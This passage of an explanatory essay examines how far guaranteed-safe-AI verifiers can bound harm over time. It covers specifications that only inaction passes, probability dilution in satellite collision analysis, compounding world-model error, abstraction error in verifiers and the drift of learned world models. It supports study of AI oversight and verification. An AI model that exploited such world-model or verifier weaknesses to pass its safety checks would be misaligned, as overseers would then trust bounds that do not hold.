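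Suppose 100 people die in traffic each year in a city of a million, with or without the AI. Once the runs with and without the AI have diverged completely, almost none of the victims are the same. The probability that at least one person dies only in the run with the AI then exceeds one in ten thousand after about half a minute, and the AI fails the test. An AI that halved the number of deaths would also fail, about half a minute later. Doing nothing always passes, because the two runs are then identical.

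This is an inference from the formula. It assumes that small disturbances spread until they change who gets hurt, and that the world model represents this spread. If the modeller treats "this person crashes on 3 May" as one of the unknowns that stay fixed in both runs, the same person crashes in both and the problem disappears, but only because the modeller has assumed that the AI cannot influence the crash.

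### The paralysis argument

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) raises a similar problem for human ethics. On a common view, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing harm or for benefiting people. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that almost everything we do causes many unforeseeable harms and benefits, so if the harms count for more, we should do as little as possible. They regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the common view.

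Their main mechanism is conception. A difference of milliseconds can decide which sperm fertilises an egg, so driving to the supermarket and holding up traffic may change which children are born. They estimate that an action which slightly alters 700,000 days of people's lives has probably changed one conception. A grid AI that slightly altered the day of each of a million customers would exceed this figure in one day. Some of the people born as a result later kill someone while driving.

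MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a red herring in this debate. They note that systems can depend sensitively on their starting state without being chaotic, and that chaotic systems are disordered in their details but ordered on a large scale. Both points also apply to the specification. It fails whenever disturbances spread far enough to change who the victims are, whatever the mechanism. It also fails because it depends on a detail, which person dies, when only the large-scale order, how many people die, is predictable.

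The specification is even stricter than the moral view that MacAskill and Mogensen criticise, because it gives benefits no weight, whereas that view gives them less weight than harms. Their preferred solution is to accept a demanding duty to improve the long-term future, but this cannot fix the formula, which has no term for improvement.

### Repairing the specification

The simplest repair is to require that the expected total number of victims with the AI exceed the number without it by no more than a small margin. The harmless AI in the example would then pass, with 100 deaths in each run, and so would the one that halves the deaths. But an AI that deliberately killed one person to save two would also pass, which the person-by-person comparison was meant to prevent.

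Totals are also hard to estimate precisely. In the city of a million, chance alone makes the difference between two diverged runs vary by about 14 deaths a year. A verifier that relied on simulation would need about 20 billion pairs of runs to reduce the standard error to 0.0001 deaths.

Another repair is to compare each person's *risk* before anyone knows how events will turn out. After the runs have diverged, a given driver has the same one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying each year in both, so the AI has not raised the driver's risk. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a similar idea against the paralysis argument. According to the post, the morally relevant sense of causing an outcome is making it more likely. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a related reply, that an unforeseeable harm is justified when the action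 did not worsen anyone's prospects, and find it unconvincing.

Comparing risks has another weakness when used in a specification. If an AI poisoned the water and killed 50 people in the city, with no way to predict which ones, it would raise each resident's risk by only one in 20,000. The AI would pass if the limit of one in 10,000 applied to each person separately.

Adding up all the increases in risk and ignoring all the decreases would close both gaps. The poisoning adds 50 expected deaths, and killing one person to save two adds one, so both fail. The harmless AI adds nothing, however long the period. But the calculation would have to be extremely precise. With a million residents, an error of one in ten billion in each person's risk would add up to the whole limit. The verifier could never measure an effect so small, so it would have to prove, perhaps by a symmetry argument, that the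 AI's effect on most people is exactly zero on average.

Developers can also avoid the problem by applying the original formula only to short periods. Within an hour, a change in the grid's output affects the people whose lights go out but has hardly begun to change who crashes next spring. Developers would still have to choose the baseline carefully. If an AI already runs the grid, "doing nothing" might mean a blackout, and almost any behaviour looks good compared with a blackout. Handing control to human engineers would be a fairer baseline.

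### When ignorance makes the number smaller

A low probability of harm can also be misleading because it reflects poor data. Satellite operators know this problem well. When two objects in orbit are about to pass each other, analysts estimate how far apart they will be and how uncertain that distance is, and from these they compute the probability of a collision. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine what happens to this probability as the tracking data get worse. For two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss of 50 metres, their figures come to:

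| Uncertainty of the relative position (standard deviation) | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.2% |
| 35 m | 1.5% |
| 200 m | 0.12% |
| 1,600 m | 0.002% |

More uncertainty at first raises the calculated probability of a collision, but beyond about 35 metres, further uncertainty lowers it. This effect is called *probability dilution*. The same total probability is spread over a larger area, so less of it falls on the small disk in which the objects would collide. For large uncertainties, doubling the standard deviation divides the result by about four. Discarding half the radar data could therefore make the satellites look safer, even though their paths would be unchanged.

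If the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, the analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. Balch and colleagues call this false confidence. They prove that every probability distribution of the usual continuous kind gives high confidence to some false statements, almost regardless of the data. Their example is the statement that the true value lies outside a tiny region drawn around it. People normally have no reason to ask about such a region, but satellite analysts do because a collision corresponds to one.

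A post on the forum LessWrong, *The False Confidence Theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, replies that a low probability of collision is correct when we know nothing about two satellites, because few pairs collide. This is a fair defence of the number as an average over many pairs. An insurer of thousands of satellites could use it, provided that the real positions are scattered as widely as the estimates suggest. The number is much less useful to an operator who wants to know whether a particular pass is safe.

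In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, NASA's collision analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare the problem to two cars in a large car park. If we know the cars are on opposite sides, we can be confident that they are not next to each other. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be next to each other, but we know nothing about where in it these two cars are. The analysts accept that a low probability calculated from poor data does not support any conclusion about safety.

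They nevertheless advise operators not to move a satellite on such grounds. Manoeuvres carry risks of their own, and operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which accounts for about 95% of potential collisions. They also tested a stricter rule based on Balch's work, under which operators move the satellite unless a region of likely positions excludes a collision. In past data from twelve NASA spacecraft, with decisions made one day ahead, this rule would have raised the number of manoeuvres for poorly tracked passes from 33 to 335.

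The disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020) reports that Balch wants operators to demand proof that a pass will *not* end in a collision. Hejduk and colleagues want evidence of danger before anyone acts. Guaranteed safe AI places the burden where Balch does, since the developer has to show that the system is safe. A verifier must therefore not accept a low probability that comes from ignorance, such as the satellites' 0.002%, which would change with a better radar. The logistic map's 6.4% is a frequency that follows from the map's rules, so it stays the same however badly someone measures x.

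Analysts have several ways to avoid dilution. They can calculate the collision probability at every smaller level of uncertainty and use the highest result. In one past case that Hejduk and colleagues describe, this raised the figure from about one in 1.4 million to one in 2,200, well above the usual threshold for a manoeuvre. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, instead use a method that limits how often the analyst is wrongly confident. They simulated satellites that were barely on a collision course. However noisy the data, their method gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of cases, whereas the standard calculation gave higher confidence in a miss as the noise grew. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, including Hejduk, apply the same principle to real close approaches in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025).

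These methods give wider margins and more false alarms, which for an AI system means the verifier rejects more safe actions.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Dilution also explains why a risk can seem to grow when nothing has become more dangerous. In December 2024 a survey telescope discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. As astronomers made more observations, the estimated probability of impact rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and then fell to nearly zero, according to AAS Nova's *An Update on Asteroid 2024 YR4 from JWST* (2025).

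The asteroid's path had not meaningfully changed. Suppose its possible positions on that day form a strip 800,000 km long, all equally likely, with Earth somewhere inside. Earth is about 12,700 km across, so it takes up 1.6% of the strip. If better data halve the strip, Earth's share doubles to 3.2%. As the strip shrinks further, Earth either fills more of it or falls outside it, as it did for 2024 YR4.

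The same thing then happened with the Moon. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in May 2025 raised the probability of a lunar impact to 4.3%, as Live Science reported. Further observations by the telescope in February 2026 reduced the uncertainty of the asteroid's position in the sky from 700 to 50 milliarcseconds. The recalculated orbit passes 22,900 km from the Moon in 2032, give or take 800 km, and rules out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

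The early figures were not mistakes. If such probabilities are well calibrated, a risk of 3.1% should fall to zero about 97 times out of 100 and rise to certainty the other three times. The average across those outcomes is still about 3.1%, so an analyst who expects a lower average should already have quoted a lower number. Astronomers had time to wait for the answer because the possible impact was almost eight years away. Satellite operators usually have to decide about two days before a close approach, and the AI on the power grid would have seconds.

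## How do errors in the world model add up over time?

The logistic map's base rate of 6.4% is trustworthy because we know the map's rule exactly. Nobody knows the rules of a power grid that well, so a proof about a model of the grid applies to the real grid only as far as the two agree. Dalrymple and colleagues put a number on this in a footnote. Suppose a verifier has proved that an AI satisfies its specification for n steps inside the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. In the real world, the AI then satisfies the specification with probability at least

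(1 − ε)ⁿ

For small errors this is about 1 − nε, so the allowance for model error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### Running the model alongside the world

The footnote gives no derivation, but a standard technique called *coupling* provides one. Suppose the real grid and the modelled grid start in the same state and are controlled by the same AI, and that a power line has a 0.5% chance of failing in the next step in the real grid but a 0.3% chance in the modelled one. We can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for both grids. The real line fails if the number is below 0.005, and the modelled line fails if it is below 0.003. The two grids then differ only if the number falls between these values, which has a probability of 0.2%.

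The same method works for any number of possible outcomes. If the probability of each event differs by at most ε between the two grids, we can draw the two next states together so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the grids have matched at every step so far, the AI sees the same situation in both and acts the same way, so the argument applies again to the next step. The grids therefore match for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

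If they agree throughout, harm occurs in the real grid only if it also occurs in the model. After a disagreement, the proof no longer says anything about the real grid, so a cautious verifier counts every disagreement as harm:

P(harm in the real world) ≤ P(harm in the model) + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The footnote covers the case in which the first term on the right is zero. The whole limit is then available for model error. If the AI on the hypothetical grid acts every five seconds and the limit is one in ten thousand, the guarantee lasts this long:

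| Model error per step (ε) | Bound stays within one in ten thousand for | Bound reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 step (5 seconds) | 10 hours |
| 1 in a million | 100 steps (8 minutes) | 40 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 steps (14 hours) | 11 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 million steps (58 days) | 1,100 years |

Thirty years contain about 189 million five-second steps. For a bound to cover all of them, the model could be wrong at most once in 1.9 trillion steps. Longer steps alone don't solve the problem. A model that predicts a whole hour at once needs only 1/720 as many steps, but it will probably be wrong on a larger share of them.

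### The error rate has to hold after every history

The derivation tacitly assumes that ε limits the error after every history the AI could encounter, not just the average error. Suppose a model is always wrong in ice storms and perfect in all other weather, and ice storms made up one in a million steps of the test data. Its average error is one in a million, but an eight-minute guarantee based on that average fails at the first step if an ice storm is under way.

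Developers have to measure the world model's error before deployment, usually on data that other controllers produced. They therefore cannot average the error over the histories that this AI will produce in the real world, though such an average would be enough. *Model-based reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to act using a learned model of its environment, has the same difficulty. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an error bound with two terms, one for the model's error on the recorded data and one for how far the new agent's behaviour departs from the behaviour that produced those data.

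The second term can be large because planning tends to favor actions that the model wrongly rates as good. If the model wrongly treats an overloaded line as safe, a plan that overloads the line looks better than it is, and the AI is likely to choose it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, warns that the more an agent plans with a flawed model, the more it may exploit the model's errors.

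The size of ε also depends on what counts as an error. A model that predicts a grid frequency of exactly 50.0132 Hz will be wrong at almost every step, so its ε is close to one. The formula is useful only if the model predicts a range or a probability distribution. A predicted range is wrong only if the real value falls outside it. Wider ranges lower ε, but they also let more harmful outcomes into the model, which raises the first term of the bound.

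### Probabilities, totals and distances

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a close relative of this bound the *simulation lemma*. It limits how much the value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can differ between a model and the real environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the real and modelled probabilities overlap. In the notation used here, the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a simpler linear bound, in which the error in the probability of any event at step n is at most nε or one, whichever is smaller.

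Totals can err much faster. Suppose the operator wants to know the expected number of steps that the grid will spend in a blackout. A disagreement at the first step can spoil the prediction for every later step, so the possible errors are ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, which add up to εn(n − 1)/2. With an ε of one in a million, the two kinds of prediction can err by at most:

| Number of steps | Error in the probability of a blackout | Error in the expected time in blackout |
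|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 percentage points | half a step |
| 10,000 | 1 percentage point | 50 steps |

Part of this growth reflects that a longer period contains more steps. As a share of the period, the error rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, which is again linear. The formula also breaks down over very long periods. For ten million steps, it allows an error of 50 million steps, five times the length of the period. Lobel and Parr explain that older versions of the lemma allow the same probability to be misplaced repeatedly, until the misplaced amount exceeds the total probability. Their own bound never exceeds the largest possible total. They also construct a case where the error equals their bound, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions.

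A similar case shows that (1 − ε)ⁿ is tight too. If the lights always stay on in the model, but the real grid fails with probability ε at each step, the real probability of harm over n steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

These results favour specifications about events, such as a limit on the probability of any blackout, because model error affects them only linearly. A limit on the expected number of victims, one of the repairs discussed for the person-by-person specification, adds up harm over many steps, so model error can affect it quadratically. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications with unlimited values for a different reason, namely that an AI should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then stop optimising. The limit on blackouts also meets this requirement.

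The gap between the predicted and the real state can grow exponentially, as in a chaotic system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that if each step can multiply the existing error by a factor L and adds a new error, the total after H steps grows roughly like Lᴴ when L is above one. If L is below one, the total stays bounded. For example, with L = ½ and a new error of 1 mm per step, it never exceeds 2 mm.

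The linear bound on probabilities holds even when distances grow exponentially, because coupling uses only the chance that the two grids disagree at all, which doesn't depend on how far they drift apart afterwards. The drawback is that a disagreement of a millimetre counts as much as one of a kilometre.

### Errors that the verifier adds

Even with a perfect world model, the bound would not be exact. A power grid's frequency can take infinitely many values, so a verifier can't check them one by one. It usually divides them into a finite number of cells and treats all the values in a cell alike.

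Suppose a controller shrinks a frequency deviation by 10% at every step, and each step with a deviation of 1 unit or more carries a blackout risk of one in 100,000. A deviation that starts below 2 units falls below 1 within seven steps, so the total risk is at most 0.007%. Now suppose the verifier groups all deviations between 1 and 2 into a single cell. A deviation of 1.9 falls to 1.71, which is still in the cell, while a deviation of 1.05 leaves it. Because the verifier records only which cell the system is in, the probability of staying there could be anywhere between zero and one.

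Researchers call a model with such ranges an *interval Markov decision process*. To keep the bound sound, the verifier has to use the worst value in the range at every step. In the example, it must allow for the system staying in the dangerous cell forever. Its bound passes 0.01% after ten steps and 50% after about 69,000 steps, and eventually approaches 100%, although the true risk never exceeds 0.007%.

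Making the cells a tenth as wide would solve the problem here, because every deviation would leave its cell at the next step. But with four variables, that takes 10,000 times as many cells, and a national grid has thousands of variables.

The bound can also drift upwards when the verifier tracks which states the system can reach. A swinging pendulum's state moves around a circle when its position is plotted against its speed in suitable units. Suppose the possible states form a small square, which turns by 45 degrees at each step without changing size. If the verifier can only store upright boxes, it has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one whose sides are 1.41 times as long. It then repeats this with the larger box. The box's sides are about 11 times as long as those of the true set after seven steps, and 1,024 times as long after twenty. Once the box touches a harmful state, the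 verifier can no longer exclude harm. A verifier with boxes that turn with the system would avoid this growth, but real systems also bend and stretch their sets of states in ways that no simple shape fits.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined boxes with worst-case probabilities to check two neural-network controllers, one that kept a pendulum upright and one that balanced a pole on a moving cart. Each action had a 20% chance of being carried out twice. A box counted as a failure if it contained even one failed state. The calculation reached seven steps ahead and needed up to about 225,000 abstract states for the pendulum. Splitting the boxes that looked unsafe lowered many of the bounds and revealed new safe regions, so part of the apparent risk had come from the size of the boxes. The physics was known exactly, so ε was zero.

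In online comments under the name davidad, Dalrymple accepts that such bounds may be too loose to justify deploying an AI, even though a verifier can compute sound ones in finite time. The AI would then stay contained, which he calls "a flop rather than a foom", meaning a disappointment rather than a catastrophe. He also doesn't expect existing methods of this kind to scale well. A crude verifier leads to a flop because it makes the bound too high, and the AI is less useful as a result. But an error in the world model can make the bound too low, and people could die if the AI is deployed on the strength of it.

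### How fast do learned world models drift?

Engineers can write down the equations of a pendulum, but for more complex environments, developers often train a neural network to predict the next state from the current one. They then feed each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors at one step distort the input for the next.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested what drives this growth. They built an artificial system with three variables in which they could choose whether disturbances faded or grew. The networks' error soon levelled off when disturbances faded, but rose too fast to plot when they grew. Adding random noise made the predictions worse but did not make the error grow faster. Adding variables did not speed up the growth either, provided the system was equally stable. The design of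 the network mattered less than the system it had to predict.

Lambert and colleagues found that the errors usually levelled off when the predictions were already useless for control, so the levelling off offers limited reassurance. On the artificial system, always predicting zero did about as well as using the networks, as one would expect beyond the predictability horizon.

Newer models drift more slowly, but as with the learned weather models, good short-term predictions still don't guarantee good long-term ones. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several models in simple simulated environments and found that one model's error was fairly low at first but later grew exponentially. *PAN* (2025), in which the developers describe their own video-based world model, reports that all the models they compared became less consistent over time, at very different rates.

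*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of one model on a navigation task. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of up to seven. On short tasks, the more accurate versions planned better. On the longer task, the two most accurate versions did worse than an agent that acted at random, and a developer who chose the version with the lowest one-step error would have picked the worst planner of the three. The versions also differed in how much of the past they used, so accuracy may not explain these results.

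*WorldRoamBench* (2026) tested twelve models that generate a video world a user can move through. It measured how well the movement in the video matched the user's commands, with credit for partial matches. Average accuracy was 85.2% in 15-second videos, 86.1% in 30-second videos and 79.6% in one-minute videos. As the videos got longer, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.1%, while another's fell from 97.9% to 74.7%.

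Several methods slow the drift. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), a model of a small drone's flight added about 0.06 units of error per step around the thirtieth step, compared with 0.14 for an older design. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100 steps of recorded robot actions through three models. By the end, one model's predicted images were severely corrupted in all three trajectories from one set of tasks, while the newly proposed model's predictions degraded less. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) used 100 models together, where earlier work had used five, and rescaled the values inside each network. With this rescaling, the distance a predicted state can move from its starting point grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. This keeps predictions from exploding,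 but they can still be wrong. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several such remedies are useful but none eliminates the problem.

Models that predict in words have a similar weakness. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites a test in which leading models did little better than chance at predicting the results of several physical actions in a row, while people remained highly accurate.

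### Predicting the chance of an accident

Most of these studies measure image quality or the accuracy of positions. A harm bound needs the probability of an accident, which a few researchers have tried to predict. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) used camera images from a simulated racing car to estimate the probability that the car would still be on the track some steps later. Some predictors forecast the future with a world model and then judged whether the forecast was safe, while the others estimated the probability directly from the present images. For each predictor, the researchers calculated a margin of error designed to hold in 95% of cases.

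| Steps ahead | Margin with one of the world models | Margin with one of the direct predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ± 3 percentage points | ± 0.5 points |
| 100 | ± 29 points | ± 2 points |
| 200 | ± 41 points | ± 2 points |

At 200 steps, a predicted safety of 90% from this world model was compatible with a true value of 49%. The researchers had expected the world models to do best over long periods, and they attributed the unexpected result to the difficulty of learning dynamics that stay coherent. The large gap did not appear in their second test, a pole balanced on a cart.

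Two years later, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin extended this work in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), using newer networks and a physical model car. They reported the opposite ranking, with world models now doing better over long periods. They still found that compounding errors push the forecast images away from anything in the training data, which makes the probabilities from the part of the system that judges safety unreliable. Their remedy is to keep adapting that part while the system runs. The reversal suggests that the earlier world models did worse partly because of how they were built.

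A model may also detect an accident without being able to predict it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studied a robot that handled a bottle and could not always tell whether the bottle was full. The researchers wanted their safety filter to let through at most about 12% of the movements that would end in a spill. With a model that used only camera images, they had to reject every movement with a predicted risk above 2%, because the model had predicted a risk below 2% for roughly one in eight real spills. With a model that used additional sensors, they could raise the threshold to 24%.

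These figures cannot be used directly as ε in (1 − ε)ⁿ, because they are averages over test cases and ε has to hold after the worst history. They do show how far learned models are from the required accuracy. A filter that misses 12% of spills may be useful in a robot, but its miss rate is about a thousand times higher than a limit of one in ten thousand.

### A worse model favours a shorter plan

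If errors in its model accumulate, an agent may do better by planning less far ahead, as *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis, 2015) showed. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead ignores later consequences, but planning many steps ahead gives it more ways to fit its plan to accidental errors in the model, much as a complicated curve can fit the noise in a small set of data. The best planning horizon lies in between and gets longer as the model improves.

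As a made-up example, suppose an agent loses 1/H by ignoring everything after step H, and εH from model error. The total loss is lowest when H = 1/√ε, so the agent should plan 100 steps ahead if ε is one in ten thousand, but only ten with a model a hundred times worse. In practice, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives quadratic error growth as the reason some researchers run their models for fewer than ten steps. With better models, longer runs can help, and *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* found that they improved robots' performance within the range it tested.

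Unlike a planner, a verifier cannot choose the horizon that gives the best results, because a blackout at step 101 still counts as harm even if the plan ends at step 100. Shortening the plan helps only if something else covers the later steps.

### Can slightly wrong equations ruin a probability forecast?

Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that ensembles fail when the equations themselves are slightly wrong. All members then share the mistake, so the probabilities can be badly misleading. This is called the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

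The logistic map shows how a small error in a model can grow. Suppose the true factor is 4, but the modeller uses 3.95. Starting from 0.3, the true value at step 5 is 0.088, while the model predicts 0.357. If the modeller runs an ensemble of starting states to allow for a measurement error of 10⁻⁶, the ensemble is still less than 0.0001 wide at step 5. Every member is close to 0.357, so the ensemble assigns the true value zero probability. A wider ensemble might include the true value, but it isn't guaranteed to.

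Eric Winsberg and several co-authors dispute how general this is. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) object to drawing conclusions about climate projections from the simple fish population model that Frigg and colleagues used as their example. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019) question whether mathematics supports the claim that small changes to a model's equations commonly have such drastic effects.

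The two sides can both be right, because they mean different things by a "small" model error. By the coupling argument, if the model's probabilities for each next step are within ε of the true ones, its probabilities after n steps are within nε, which rules out a hawkmoth effect. The logistic map example doesn't meet this condition. The model's rule is only about 1% off, but it predicts one definite value and reality produces another, so ε is 1 from the start.

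Randomness in the real system can greatly reduce the error caused by a wrong equation. Predictions with factors of 4 and 3.95 never differ by more than 0.0125 from the same starting point. If random disturbances spread each outcome evenly over a range 0.2 wide, the two ranges overlap almost completely and ε is about 6%. This is much lower than the 100% without disturbances, but still far too high for a harm bound.

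Winsberg's side has a stronger case for long-run averages than for rare extremes, and harm is usually a rare extreme. In the earlier example, changing the parameter from 4 to 3.95 removed all values above 0.99. When bounding harm, it therefore seems wise to assume that wrong equations can matter a great deal until someone has shown otherwise for that system.

A verifier can allow for errors in its equation by considering a set of equations. If it allows every factor between 3.9 and 4, the forecasts for step 5 include the true value, but the range is wider and the bound is higher. This works only if the set contains the real equation or one that behaves like it. The guarantee that Bengio and colleagues give for their harm bound has the same requirement. In the simplest of their settings, where observations are independent, a learner without access to the true theory settles on the theories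 closest to it. The guarantee then no longer applies, since a theory can be close on average and still miss the failure that causes harm. They list as an open problem how to avoid needing a single theory that models everything correctly.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool called Hypothesis, makes a more basic objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who presents a proof relative to a world model still has to convince him that the model matches reality and that the verification is sound. In his words, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather the effort went directly into working out what could go wrong and why. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it.

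Dalrymple and colleagues answer, as mentioned earlier, that a world model only makes explicit what every safety strategy assumes. This is true, but the assumptions are only sometimes easier to check in a world model. Hatfield-Dodds himself points out that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools to analyse. A model of a turbine is much simpler, and several AIs can share it. Experts can also criticise an explicit assumption before anything goes wrong, whereas one hidden in a neural network's training data may go unnoticed.

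The arithmetic of (1 − ε)ⁿ nevertheless supports his objection when the evidence for the model comes only from testing. To show with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million, developers need about three million steps without an error. On the hypothetical grid, this takes almost six months and justifies a guarantee of eight minutes. A thirty-year guarantee would take 900,000 years of error-free testing under the same conditions. Testing the AI itself for blackouts would take just as long, so the detailed world model does not reduce the testing needed.

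The reduction in observation time has to come from knowledge beyond error counts. The most ambitious proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues is a world model formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Physicists have tested these laws in so many ways that nobody needs to watch one turbine for centuries to trust that it conserves energy. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would be extremely hard to compute. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they want the verifier to check a set of possible behaviours. For the grid's customers and attackers, the verifier's result would then depend less on a tiny ε and more on whether the AI can keep the power on whatever those people do.

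## How far ahead can different kinds of harm be bounded today?

Several fields publish risk figures for stated periods, from a few weeks for epidemics to a million years for nuclear waste. The length of the period depends more on which quantity the experts chose to bound and what they agreed not to predict than on the quality of their models.

### A century of asteroid positions

NASA's Sentry software calculates the probability that a known asteroid will hit Earth within the next 100 years, according to NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions for Impact Risk Assessment*. Telescopes never measure an asteroid's position exactly, so many slightly different orbits fit the observations. The original Sentry of 2002 checked orbits along a single line through the range of possible orbits. Sentry-II starts from thousands of random orbits throughout the range and looks for ones that end in an impact. JPL,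 which runs the software, reports in *NASA’s Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (2021) that Sentry-II can find impacts with odds as low as a few in ten million. Plain simulation would need about ten million runs without an impact to exclude a probability of three in ten million.

Weather forecasts lose their value within weeks, but an asteroid's path can be predicted much further ahead because little disturbs it between close passes by planets. Earth travels the length of its own diameter in about seven minutes, so predicting an impact requires knowing the asteroid's arrival time to within minutes. If an asteroid circles the Sun every 1.5 years and astronomers know this period to within one second, the timing error can grow with each orbit to about one minute after a century and eleven minutes after a thousand years.

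A close pass by a planet makes the error grow much faster. The planet's gravity changes the asteroid's period by an amount that depends on the exact distance of the pass, so two nearly identical orbits end up with different periods. After several passes, the orbits may be completely different. Sunlight also pushes the asteroid slightly, because the side it warms gives off heat after rotating into the shade. This *Yarkovsky effect* hardly matters over a few years but can shift the path significantly over decades and centuries. Sentry-II can account for it automatically, which the first Sentry could not do.

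Each asteroid therefore has its own predictability horizon. Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues (2023) report in *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* that neighbouring paths can separate within decades for the asteroid Apophis, but only after tens of thousands of years for Eros. Astronomers tracked another asteroid, 1950 DA, for 17 days in 1950 and then lost it for fifty years. After its rediscovery they found a possible impact in 2880, and a later analysis put the probability at about one in 4,000. Such an analysis works one or two centuries ahead for most of the dangerous asteroids.

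### A thousand years of orbits

To look further ahead, Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues stopped trying to predict where the asteroids will be. An impact requires that the two orbits come close enough together and that both bodies arrive at that place at the same time. Only the second condition depends on timing. The shortest distance between two orbits, wherever the bodies are on them, is the *minimum orbit intersection distance*, or MOID. The asteroid can never be nearer to Earth than this, so

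P(impact by time T) ≤ P(MOID falls below Earth's effective radius by time T)

Earth's effective radius is larger than its real radius because its gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss. It equals the real radius multiplied by √(1 + (11.2/v)²), where v is the approach speed in kilometres per second. At 20 km/s, the effective radius is about 15% larger.

The MOID depends on the size, shape and orientation of the orbits, which usually change slowly and predictably. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and characterizing the evolution of minimum orbit intersection distance*, calculated it for near-Earth asteroids over the next 200 years. A straight line describes the change well for most of them, but some depart far from it.

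Astronomers have found around 95% of the estimated 962 near-Earth asteroids of about a kilometre or more, and none of those found threatens Earth in the next century. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues simulated the known ones for 1,000 years, running each 21 times from slightly different starting orbits. Forty of them now have orbits that come within 1.5 million km of Earth's orbit, about four times the distance to the Moon. The runs agree on this number to within one for the next 500 years, but by the end of the 1,000 years it could be anywhere from 26 to 72. Almost 150 asteroids have orbits that come that close at some point. The others never do, so the researchers could rule out impacts by most of the population over that period.

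This is not a proof in the verifier's sense. Alone, 21 runs with no dangerous orbit exclude only probabilities above about 14%. The confidence comes mostly from well-tested physics and from how little the runs differ. For an asteroid like 2021 UY9, the simulated orbits stay close together and far from Earth's in every run. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues say that finding very improbable impacts was outside the scope of their work.

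Some asteroids have a small MOID at a time when their positions can no longer be predicted. For these, the researchers use a base rate. Once the uncertainty in an asteroid's position along its orbit exceeds 10 degrees, they treat every position as equally likely. The yearly probability of a pass within a distance d is then proportional to √(d² − m²), where m is the MOID, and is zero if m is larger than d. Asteroid 1994 PC1 has the highest probability. Its position is predictable until about 2540, and its orbit stays within the Moon's distance of Earth's orbit for 98% of the millennium. By this method, its average chance of passing inside the Moon's distance is 0.015% per year. Most such passes would still miss Earth by a wide margin, since the Moon is about 60 Earth radii away.

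Just before the switch from prediction to base rate, an asteroid's position is too uncertain to predict precisely but not uncertain enough to treat all positions as equally likely. Five asteroids had close passes around this time, so the researchers checked the top-ranked cases by hand.

Some quantities in a power grid also change slowly. Operators know roughly how many power stations there will be in five years, because each takes years to build, even though nobody can predict demand on a particular evening that far ahead. As long as available capacity exceeds the highest possible demand, a blackout from lack of supply is impossible. But storms and cyberattacks can cause blackouts even when capacity is ample. This makes it much harder to find one slowly changing condition that every blackout requires, the way every asteroid impact requires the orbits to come close.

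### Yucca Mountain: from 10,000 years to a million

The longest official safety period is a million years, for a planned underground nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit on the radiation dose that people nearby may receive from the store now covers that whole period, although the agency had long resisted going beyond 10,000 years.

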